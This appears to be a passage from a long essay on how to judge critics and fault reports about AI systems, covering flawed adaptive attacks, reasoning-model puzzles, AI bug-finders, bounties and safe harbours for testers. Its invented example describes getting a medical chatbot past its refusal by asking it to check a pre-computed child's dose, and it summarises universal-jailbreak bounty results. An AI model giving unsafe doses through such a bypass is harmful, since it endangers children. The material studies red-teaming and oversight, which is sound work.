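Critics of AI defences make mistakes too. In 2024 Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan proposed a defence for image classifiers called "Ensemble everything everywhere". It shows the classifier several versions of each picture at different resolutions and combines guesses from many of its layers. That November, Zhang, Nikolić, Carlini and colleagues (2024) reported in *Gradient Masking All-at-Once* an adaptive attack that cut the defended classifier's accuracy almost to zero.

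The attackers meant to change each pixel by no more than the usual limit of 8 steps out of 255. Their attack ran for up to twenty rounds, and each round respected the limit. But each round started from the picture the previous one had altered instead of the original, so the changes added up. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, measured changes of about 16 steps after two rounds and 31 after four. After twenty rounds the changes could reach 160 steps, and the noise overwhelmed the picture.

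Fort found the mistake by trying to reproduce the attack and then reading the critics' private code. He told them on 10 December 2024, and the first author agreed the same day. They corrected the experiment, thanked him, and published new figures. The attack reduced accuracy from 62% to 11% on the easier of two sets of photographs, and from 48% to 14% on the harder one.

The claim that the defence had almost no robustness was therefore unsupported, but the claim that it was much weaker than its builders had reported still held after the correction. The 11% is also far below the 47% that adversarial training kept on the same kind of test. Fort replied that a stronger version of his defence kept more than 20% on the harder photographs. He calls this figure preliminary, and it comes from his own attack, so a better attack might lower it.

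In his other reply, he questions what counts as a successful attack. At a lecture, he showed two altered pictures that had fooled the classifier and gave the audience a short list of possible labels. People mostly agreed with the classifier, mistaking a house for a road and a sea for a mountain. If a permitted change makes a picture look like a road to people too, it seems wrong to blame the classifier. But two pictures and a short list of labels aren't enough to establish how often this happens.

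Comparing the final picture with the original would easily have shown that the change was too large. Critics who teach others to distrust weak tests can evidently forget to test their own attack. This dispute ended quickly because Fort could read the code. When nobody checks either side, according to Schaeffer and colleagues, a false accusation can damage the reputation of good research, while someone who has published a flawed paper can point to its peer review and wait for people to lose interest.

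### *The Illusion of Thinking*

In June 2025 Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, a criticism of "reasoning" models, which write out a long train of thought before they answer. The researchers tested the models on four kinds of puzzle whose difficulty could be raised step by step. In one, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The models did well with a few discs, but beyond a certain number their accuracy fell to zero. As the puzzles approached that point, the models also began to write shorter trains of thought, though they had room for longer ones. Many readers concluded, as the title suggests, that the models' thinking was an illusion.

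Alex Lawsen answered within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which he wrote with the help of an AI model. He objected that the models had to print every move, and that the longest lists exceeded their output limit. He also pointed out that some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution, and that the Apple researchers had marked models as failing for not solving them. In these puzzles, pairs of people must cross a river in a small boat without breaking certain rules, which is impossible with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three.

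The second objection is correct, and the fault it identifies is of the same kind as a wrong answer key. The first holds only for tall towers. Moving n discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. If printing a move takes about 10 tokens and the model has 64,000, a list for 13 discs (8,191 moves) won't fit. But the models were already failing at around 8 to 10 discs, where the list takes between about 2,600 and 10,000 tokens. Lawsen later said that he had meant his reply as a joke and that it contained mistakes, but the river-crossing puzzles are still unsolvable.

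Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues then repeated both tests in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025). When the researchers used only solvable river crossings, the models solved puzzles with more than a hundred pairs. On the Tower of Hanoi, the models still had trouble at around eight discs even when they could work in stages, so lack of space didn't fully explain the difficulty.

The Apple result still shows that some models of early 2025 couldn't reliably carry out a long, simple procedure. That was worth knowing, but it doesn't show that their thinking was an illusion. A person writing down 1,023 moves would probably make a mistake too, because even rare errors add up, as in LeCun's argument about tokens. Later that year, Elliot Meyerson and colleagues used a system of many small AI agents to solve a tower of 20 discs, which takes more than a million moves, without an error.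 Each agent made one move at a time, and the agents voted.

### Flaws that AI critics find and flaws they invent

Builders increasingly use AI models as critics, and researchers have measured how often these critics are wrong. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), by Nat McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI, describes CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained to find mistakes in code. Contractors had deliberately put bugs into some of the code, so the researchers knew what there was to find. CriticGPT caught more of these bugs than human reviewers did, but it also reported more problems that did not exist. When the researchers made it write longer criticisms, it caught more bugs and reported more false problems. People who worked with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as it did alone and reported fewer false problems.

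A list of findings should end where further findings would, on average, take more time to check than they are worth. Suppose a valid finding is worth 20 hours and each finding takes 2 hours to check. If half of the first ten are valid, checking them gains 80 hours. If only 5% of the next ten are valid, checking those loses 10 hours. The builders would do better to stop after the first ten, even though 27.5% of all twenty are valid, which is above the 10% needed to break even.

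Scientific papers are a harder test. In *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (2025), Guijin Son and colleagues gave models published papers known to contain serious errors. The best model, OpenAI's o3, found 21% of the errors, and only 6% of its complaints matched a known error. Some of its other complaints may have identified real errors that nobody had noticed. In *To Err Is Human* (2025), Federico Bianchi and colleagues used the newer GPT-5 to look for objective mistakes in AI papers, such as wrong formulas. Experts checked 316 of its complaints and confirmed 263, or 83%, though most of the mistakes were minor. The 6% and 83% figures come from different tasks, so they don't measure how much the models improved.

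In 2026 the curl team checked three batches of findings. Two came from searches that used AI, and the third probably did too. The last column shows how much a confirmed flaw would have to be worth to justify the time spent checking, assuming each finding took two hours to check and nothing else in the batch had any value.

| Search | Findings | Confirmed as security flaws | Share | Value needed |
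|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos, May | 5 | 1 | 20% | 10 hours |
| Trail of Bits, June | 22 | 1 | 5% | 44 hours |
| Anthropic's OSS Scanner, November | 45 | 5 | 11% | 18 hours |

The rows aren't strictly comparable. Mythos labelled all five of its findings "confirmed", but three described behaviour that curl's documentation already explains. Trail of Bits, a security company, sent a list of issues of varying severity, and Stenberg's letter of 12 June 2026 gives only the count so far. By November the team had also raised its standard for what counts as a security flaw.

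The November batch shows why a single error rate can mislead. Of the 40 findings that the team didn't accept as security flaws, 36 were ordinary bugs, three weren't bugs at all, and one was backwards, so its proposed repair would have created the flaw it warned about. Overall, 91% of the scanner's findings identified something that needed fixing, but only 11% identified a security flaw. If an ordinary bug is worth even one hour to the team, the break-even value of a security flaw drops from 18 hours to about 11. But Stenberg thought no user would ever run into most of the problems, and he considered leaving the programme if later batches were as trivial. Yet the same scanner had found the flaw that made the team hurry out a release in the autumn.

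### Asking for proof without end

Someone who wants to wear builders or scientists down can keep saying that they haven't proved their case, without finding or even inventing a fault. In 1964 the US Surgeon General concluded that smoking causes lung cancer in men. A 1969 memo at the tobacco company Brown & Williamson contained the line "Doubt is our product." The historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway describe in *Merchants of Doubt* (2010) how the industry answered such findings for decades by calling for more research.

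Scientists had meanwhile dealt with a real objection. The statistician Ronald Fisher, who also advised the tobacco industry, suggested that some inherited trait might make people both smoke and get cancer. In 1959 Jerome Cornfield and colleagues replied that smokers got lung cancer about nine times as often as non-smokers. For a hidden trait to explain the whole difference, it would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers, and nobody knew of any such trait. If one non-smoker in ten had it, nine smokers in ten would need to have it, and if one non-smoker in eight had it, the explanation would be impossible.

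Fisher was wrong, but he named a specific way the argument could fail, so others could check whether it did. In answering him, they learned how strong any hidden cause would have to be. A bare demand for more proof can't be shown wrong in this way, because the person making it never says what evidence would be enough. Because of Duhem's problem, there is always another assumption to question. Asking for another study takes one sentence, but carrying it out may take five years, and the companies went on selling cigarettes in the meantime.

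The chatbot firm may reasonably ask the tester to prove that her transcripts are genuine. But once she has, another hundred transcripts wouldn't make "never" any more false. If the firm retreated to a claim about how often the chatbot gives a child's dose, it could fairly ask for a larger sample, but it would have to say what rate would make it change the brochure.

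## How to judge and reward fault-finders

Someone at the chatbot firm has to decide which reports to read first, which to act on and whether to pay for any of them. It doesn't help much to ask whether a report comes with a repair, since both good and bad reports may lack one. These questions are more useful:

- Which claim does the report say is false?
- Did the failure really happen, and does it contradict that claim?
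- Can somebody else make it happen again?
- How much harm could it do?
- Is it a single case or one of a class?
- Who didn't already know about it?
- How much should it change what people believe or do?

Three invented reports show how to apply the questions. A nurse sends the firm a conversation in which the chatbot told her how much of a fever medicine to give her two-year-old. She sent the same messages fifty more times, and the chatbot refused every time. The firm finds the original conversation in its logs.

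A student notices that when parents ask the chatbot to check a dose they have already worked out, it gives them a dose by correcting their figure. He asks 200 such questions about ten medicines and gets a dose in 62 replies. He also asks for a dose directly 200 times and gets none. He publishes all 400 conversations with their dates. A pharmacist tells him that nine of the 62 doses are more than twice what a child should have.

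A consultant writes twelve pages saying that the chatbot "lacks a real understanding of childhood" and puts families at risk, but she quotes no conversations. She recommends adding a second program that scores each reply for "child awareness", and explains in detail how to build it.

The table gives each report 0, 1 or 2 points on each question.

| | Nurse | Student | Consultant |
|---|---|---|---|
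| States the claim it contradicts | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Valid | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Reproducible | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Severity | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Scope | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| New | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Should change belief or action | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 7 | 13 | 1 |

The student loses a point for novelty because testers had already got past other chatbots' refusals by asking them to check an answer. The engineers have forty conversations like the nurse's on file, but she gets a point for novelty because a hospital that believed the brochure hasn't seen any of them.

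The totals are only a rough guide. An invented transcript could earn 12 points and still be worthless, so reviewers should not consider a report further if it fails on validity. The points are most useful when two people disagree about a report, because they can see which question they answered differently.

The nurse has refuted "never", so the firm should change its brochure, but she hasn't shown much else. With no repeats in fifty tries, the failure rate for her exact messages could be anywhere from tiny to about 6%.

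The student's report should change much more. His rate is 31%, with a 95% interval of about 25% to 38%. Because he chose his questions, this isn't the rate for ordinary conversations, which the firm can estimate from its logs. If parents ask the chatbot to check a dose in one conversation out of fifty, and their questions resemble his, it gives a dose this way in about 62 in 10,000 conversations. A firm that had claimed no more than one in 10,000 would have to withdraw the claim and probably stop the chatbot from checking doses.

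The consultant may be right, but the firm can't tell what she is right about. She is the only one of the three who offers a repair, so if the firm accepted only reports with repairs, it would read hers and throw away the student's. The firm can still test her program separately by running the student's 200 questions through it. If the number of doses fell from 62 to five and the chatbot still answered harmless questions, the firm would have a good repair but still no evidence for her charge.

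### A conference track for refutations

When someone finds a serious mistake in a published machine-learning paper, often nobody has the job of judging the report. Schaeffer and colleagues propose that the main conferences set up a "Refutations and Critiques" track for reviewing such reports. Their examples of refuted work include the claims about grid cells and model collapse.

Journals can retract a paper or attach a correction, but machine-learning conferences leave both to the paper's authors. The proposal treats better reviewing before publication as impractical. Reviewers either volunteer or are required to serve, and they have only a few weeks. NeurIPS, one of the largest conferences, received over 27,000 submissions in 2025, ten times the number it received less than a decade earlier.

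Critics therefore publish wherever they can. The researcher who discovered that a new training procedure had beaten only a badly tuned rival posted the finding on Twitter, and said that the field wouldn't value a paper about it. A critique in *Distill*, a small peer-reviewed journal, has 2% as many citations as the paper it criticises. Another paper has nearly 14,000 citations, although its second author has said publicly that his co-author's results weren't reproducible. Readers have to piece this together from comments on several websites.

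Schaeffer and colleagues admit that much of their evidence is anecdote and personal experience, and that each story probably has another side. Several of them have written refutations, so they would benefit from the track.

Conferences sometimes accept refutations as ordinary papers, but the proposal gives three reasons for a separate track. First, ordinary reviewers may not care about the criticized paper, or may have ties to its authors. Second, a refutation needs different checks, such as whether those authors have had a chance to reply, and reviewers may be unable to judge it without learning who wrote it. Third, the conference could link each refutation to the paper it concerns, as journals do with corrections.

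Reviewers would judge a submission by four criteria. It should be *correct, rigorous and meticulous*, with evidence that reviewers can assess. It should be *substantive*, addressing central claims, methods or assumptions. It should be *constructive*. And it should be *significant*, which depends on how influential the criticised work is and how much the refutation changes the field's understanding.

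These overlap with the seven questions about the chatbot, but the one on significance could mislead reviewers. A paper's influence is a reasonable stand-in for harm when researchers waste years building on a famous mistake. But judging by influence would count against someone who refutes an obscure paper about a safety filter that a hospital uses.

The line between substantive and trivial criticism isn't always clear either. Reviewers are supposed to reject submissions that only complain about who deserves credit. Yet one of the proposal's examples is a prize-winning paper from 2023 whose critic said its core contribution was eight years old. He also said earlier work offered stronger guarantees, which may make his complaint substantive.

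Opponents could say that the existing system already publishes the truly important refutations, but Schaeffer and colleagues answer that it misses too many. A more serious worry is that the track would attract nitpicking and campaigns against well-known researchers, which Schaeffer and colleagues hope the four criteria and a right of reply would prevent. Refutations can also be wrong, as the overstated attack on Fort's defence was, so they suggest several rounds of discussion and a special role for the criticised authors. This might catch errors before publication, but it would also give people who dislike a refutation more chances to delay it.

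They also wrote a sample submission, which examines a paper that ICLR, another leading conference, chose for a talk in 2025. They conclude from the paper's own evidence and further experiments with its code that the evidence doesn't support the paper's central claim.

### Does "constructive" ask for an alternative?

According to the proposal, a constructive submission must try to correct the scientific record and "positively guide future research". It should explain what it adds to collective understanding, and may offer "corrections, alternative interpretations, or suggestions for better practices". It must also keep a professional tone and discuss the research, not the researchers.

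Strictly read, this doesn't require an alternative, because "potentially" makes all three offers optional. Someone who shows that a method doesn't work has guided future research by telling people not to build on it. Even Geuss's weak demand, that critics describe how things would have to be for the criticism to no longer apply, seems stricter than this wording.

But reviewers read quickly, and may start to treat the optional items as a checklist. Karl, Kemeter and colleagues (2024), in *Embracing Negative Results in Machine Learning*, describe a similar problem with ordinary papers. Conferences tell reviewers to judge novelty, significance and relevance, which are hard to assess, so reviewers look at whether a method beats the best existing score. This can reward the wrong work. Karl and colleagues cite a review in which Roberts and others found 2,212 studies of models meant to detect COVID-19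 or predict its course, examined the most promising 62 closely, and judged none of the models fit for clinical use.

Schaeffer and colleagues cite two papers to show that conferences can accept criticism, and both hint at the same habit. Agarwal and colleagues questioned Atari scores and also supplied better statistics, while Santurkar and colleagues disputed the old explanation of batch normalisation and also proposed a new one. Two papers are weak evidence, though, and NeurIPS accepted the refutation about grid cells in 2022 even though it offered no working replacement.

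The conference could avoid the problem by asking critics to say what readers should now stop believing. It could ask for a civil tone separately.

### What NeurIPS adopted in 2026

For its 2026 conference, NeurIPS changed its rules in ways that help some critics, though it has not created a track for refutations. Its Datasets and Benchmarks track, which dates from 2021, is now called Evaluations and Datasets. In the call for papers, NeurIPS (2026) invites negative results, critical analyses, audits and stress-tests of earlier evaluations, and work on the failure modes of benchmarks. In announcing the new name, NeurIPS said that a paper needn't "beat a baseline".

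Under the call, authors should explain how their work "meaningfully changes, strengthens, or enables" evaluation, which is the closest the call comes to demanding a remedy. An audit that shows that a benchmark's answer key is wrong would presumably qualify, since it changes how people should read the scores.

NeurIPS doesn't tell its reviewers to require a remedy either. Under its guidelines, a paper can be original without a new method, and exposing failure modes is "equally valuable". Reviewers of audits and replications should check that a negative result is "deep and carefully controlled". Reviewers of all papers should also consider whether others are likely to use the ideas or build on them, and a strict reviewer could mark down a pure refutation on that criterion.

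The guidance on dataset audits comes closer to requiring something new. Reviewers may give credit for significance when an audit reveals important limitations of existing datasets, but for originality they look for new standards, auditing protocols or frameworks. An auditor who used a familiar method to show that a third of a dataset's labels were wrong could do well on significance and badly on originality. That would be a pity, because people have more reason to trust a familiar method.

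Empirical criticism belongs in this track, and theoretical criticism in the main track. In its FAQ for authors, NeurIPS gives *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI*, which reports negative results about AI systems for healthcare, as an example of empirical criticism. Its theoretical example is a proof that no risk score can meet several standards of fairness at once. The main track now lets authors label a paper "Negative Results" if its main contribution is "in understanding a negative result". A critic who finds that a method fails but doesn't know why might worry that the word "understanding" excludes their paper.

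The new track covers evaluation, whereas the proposal by Schaeffer and colleagues covers published errors in general. Audits are reviewed double-blind, so a critic can't openly cite her correspondence with the people she criticises. Under the guidelines, those people also have no special right to reply.

In 2026, NeurIPS gave replicators a new place to present their work by making the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge an official track. The challenge began in 2018 by asking researchers to repeat published results. NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026* (2026) admits that the field's usual standard, novelty, doesn't reward such studies, and says that failures to reproduce a result are as valuable as confirmations.

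The track is more restricted than the announcement suggests. The journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* must first accept a paper. NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers* (2026) describes the arrangement as an experiment, limits presentations to the conference's Sydney site, and excludes the papers from its proceedings. The track also covers only claims published since 2025, so a replicator couldn't use it to correct the 2014 paper with 14,000 citations.

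It's too early to say whether critics do better under these rules. NeurIPS scheduled decisions on Evaluations and Datasets papers for 24 September 2026 and decisions for the reproducibility track for 7 October. Its October newsletter has acceptance figures for tutorials and journal papers, but no figures for either of these tracks.

NeurIPS's *Reflecting on the 2025 Review Process from the Datasets and Benchmarks Chairs* (2025) reports that the older track received 987 submissions in 2023 and 1,820 in 2024, and that it accepted 25.3% of those in 2024. These totals include papers that introduce new datasets, so they don't show how critical papers fared. NeurIPS could find out whether reviewers still want a remedy by comparing the acceptance rates of critical papers with and without one.

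### Testing systems that people already use

The student with the 400 conversations may not want to write a conference paper. He needs somewhere to send his report and some assurance that the firm won't sue him or close his account.

Software companies have long paid bounties for security flaws but have been slower to pay for reports of bad behaviour by a model. OpenAI opened a bounty programme in April 2023 with rewards from $200 to $20,000, and later raised the maximum to $100,000. It excluded problems with what the model writes, on the ground that they aren't separate bugs that can be fixed directly. Google's AI bounty of October 2025 offered up to $20,000, or $30,000 with bonuses, and also excluded jailbreaks. The student's finding would have earned nothing from either programme, because both companies paid only for the kinds of flaw they knew how to repair.

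Other programmes pay for one precisely defined failure. In August 2024 Anthropic offered invited testers up to $15,000 for a *universal jailbreak*, one that works on many dangerous questions. In a test of a new defence, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours without finding one method that worked on all ten questions. In February 2025 Anthropic opened a less restrictive version of the defence to the public. Four people got past all eight levels within a week, one of them with a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic paid out $55,000. The two versions differed, so the second result doesn't contradict the first, but it shows that failing to find a universal jailbreak in one version is weak evidence that the next has none.

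A bounty's terms may also restrict what testers can publish. OpenAI's July 2025 bounty on biological risks offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak and required participants to sign a non-disclosure agreement. Secrecy is sensible for answers that could help someone make a weapon. But if the chatbot firm required the same agreement, it could pay the student without fixing the flaw or removing "never" from its printed claim.

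An uninvited tester takes a bigger risk. Early in 2024, Gary Marcus and the artist Reid Southen reported that Midjourney, an image generator, could produce near-copies of film stills. They said Midjourney had banned Southen after he posted his first results. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) ask companies for two promises. A *legal safe harbour* is a promise not to sue people who do research in good faith and follow disclosure rules. A *technical safe harbour* is a promise not to close their accounts for that research.

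Existing protections for testers are incomplete. In 2022 the US Department of Justice told prosecutors not to bring charges under the main federal hacking law for good-faith security research. But a company can still sue or ban a tester, and it isn't clear that asking a chatbot about medicines counts as security research.

Companies can fairly object that anyone caught misusing a model would claim to be a researcher. Longpre and colleagues suggest that an independent body could approve researchers in advance or hear appeals from people whose accounts a company has closed. Either way, the company whose product is being criticized would no longer decide who counts as a researcher.

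The student may also be unsure whom to tell. If the chatbot runs on another company's model, the flaw could be in the model or in the firm's settings, and every other medical chatbot built on that model might share it. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes a standard form for reporting AI flaws and a shared system for sending the reports to everyone affected. The form would include the version tested and how to reproduce the flaw. Sharing reports would save other firms from rediscovering the flaw, but more people would also learn of it before anyone had fixed it. That matters most for flaws that builders can't patch, as with Glaze.

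Testers' access limits what they can find. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), by Stephen Casper and colleagues, distinguishes testers who can only send questions to a system from those who can inspect its internal workings or read the records of how its builders made it. The student managed with questions alone. To find out how many parents had received a wrong dose, he would need the firm's logs. The firm has reason to be careful with parents' conversations, so it could let him submit a query and give him only the count. It would also need to keep the version he tested available so that others could check his result after the next update.

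### What each kind of payment encourages

If the firm paid $100 for every valid conversation, the student could collect $6,200 by sending his 62 one at a time, but only $100 by explaining in a single report what they had in common. Paying per finding therefore encourages people to report failures of the same kind separately, which makes it harder for the builders to see the cause.

Payment by severity removes that incentive. If a serious class of failures earns $5,000, the student does better to send one report and spend a few more days finding out how far the flaw extends. But a firm that rates severity itself saves money by rating reports low, and testers earn more by making their reports sound alarming, so it helps if a third party does the rating. Any bounty may also attract reports of invented flaws, as curl's maintainers found.

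Bounties also give testers less reason to keep looking as a system improves. A tester who expects to spend 40 hours looking, with a 10% chance of a $5,000 prize, earns $12.50 an hour on average. Once the firm has repaired the easy flaws and the chance has fallen to 2%, she averages $2.50 an hour and will probably look for other work. Reports then dwindle, and an outsider can't tell whether that is because the chatbot has become safe or because the testers have left.

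A salaried team gets paid whether or not it finds faults, so it can keep looking and has less reason to hide or inflate a clean result. Its employer can check that it is looking hard by planting faults, as Zimmermann and colleagues did with image classifiers. But if the employer also built the product, the same managers may want to release it on time, choose what the team tests, and decide whether outsiders learn the results.

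An experiment with factories, rather than AI, provides evidence that it matters who chooses and pays the inspector. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories hired the auditors who measured their pollution. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to change this for a randomly chosen group of factories. The regulator assigned auditors to these factories at random, the auditors received a fixed fee from a common fund, and other people rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories went on to pollute less.

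The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the source of the money. Anyone with the right equipment can also recheck a pollution reading, but two honest testers may disagree about whether a chatbot's reply was harmful. A tester who is independent of the builder can still have a stake in the result. For instance, a campaign group that raises money by exposing dangerous products would rather find a dangerous chatbot than a safe one.

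### Critics with money, access or influence

It seems reasonable to expect more from some critics than from the student. FFmpeg's volunteers made this argument about Google, which had the engineers to write a patch. A government institute with full access to a model may be able to find the cause of a failure in a day, when outsiders couldn't find it at all. A health-service manager who can close the chatbot is choosing what parents will use instead, so there is good reason to apply the Mohist rule to her.

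Influential critics also do more damage when they are wrong. The critic the chatbot firm hired found 80% of flaws and raised no false alarms, which made her work worth 4. If she wrongly reported flaws in 10% of safe chatbots, and the manager closed every chatbot she reported, her work would be worth only about 3, because parents would sometimes lose a safe chatbot. At 42%, it would be worth nothing. An anonymous tester with the same error rate would do less harm, since people would check the tester's reports before acting on them.

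Requiring even critics like these to supply a remedy would still be a mistake. Google could respond by withholding each report until a patch was ready, which would leave users exposed, or by no longer looking for flaws. An auditor who designs the repair will later have to judge her own work. For a similar reason, the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 bars accounting firms from designing financial systems for companies whose accounts they audit. Critics also usually get access to a system from its builder, who could assign them so much repair work that they had no time left to test.

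What people can fairly ask of a critic depends on the critic's money, access and authority. A rich company can pay someone else to write the repair. An institute with special access can publish details nobody else could get, such as which versions have the flaw. Before she decides, the manager can compare closing the chatbot with leaving it open, and she can reopen the telephone line if parents will need it again.
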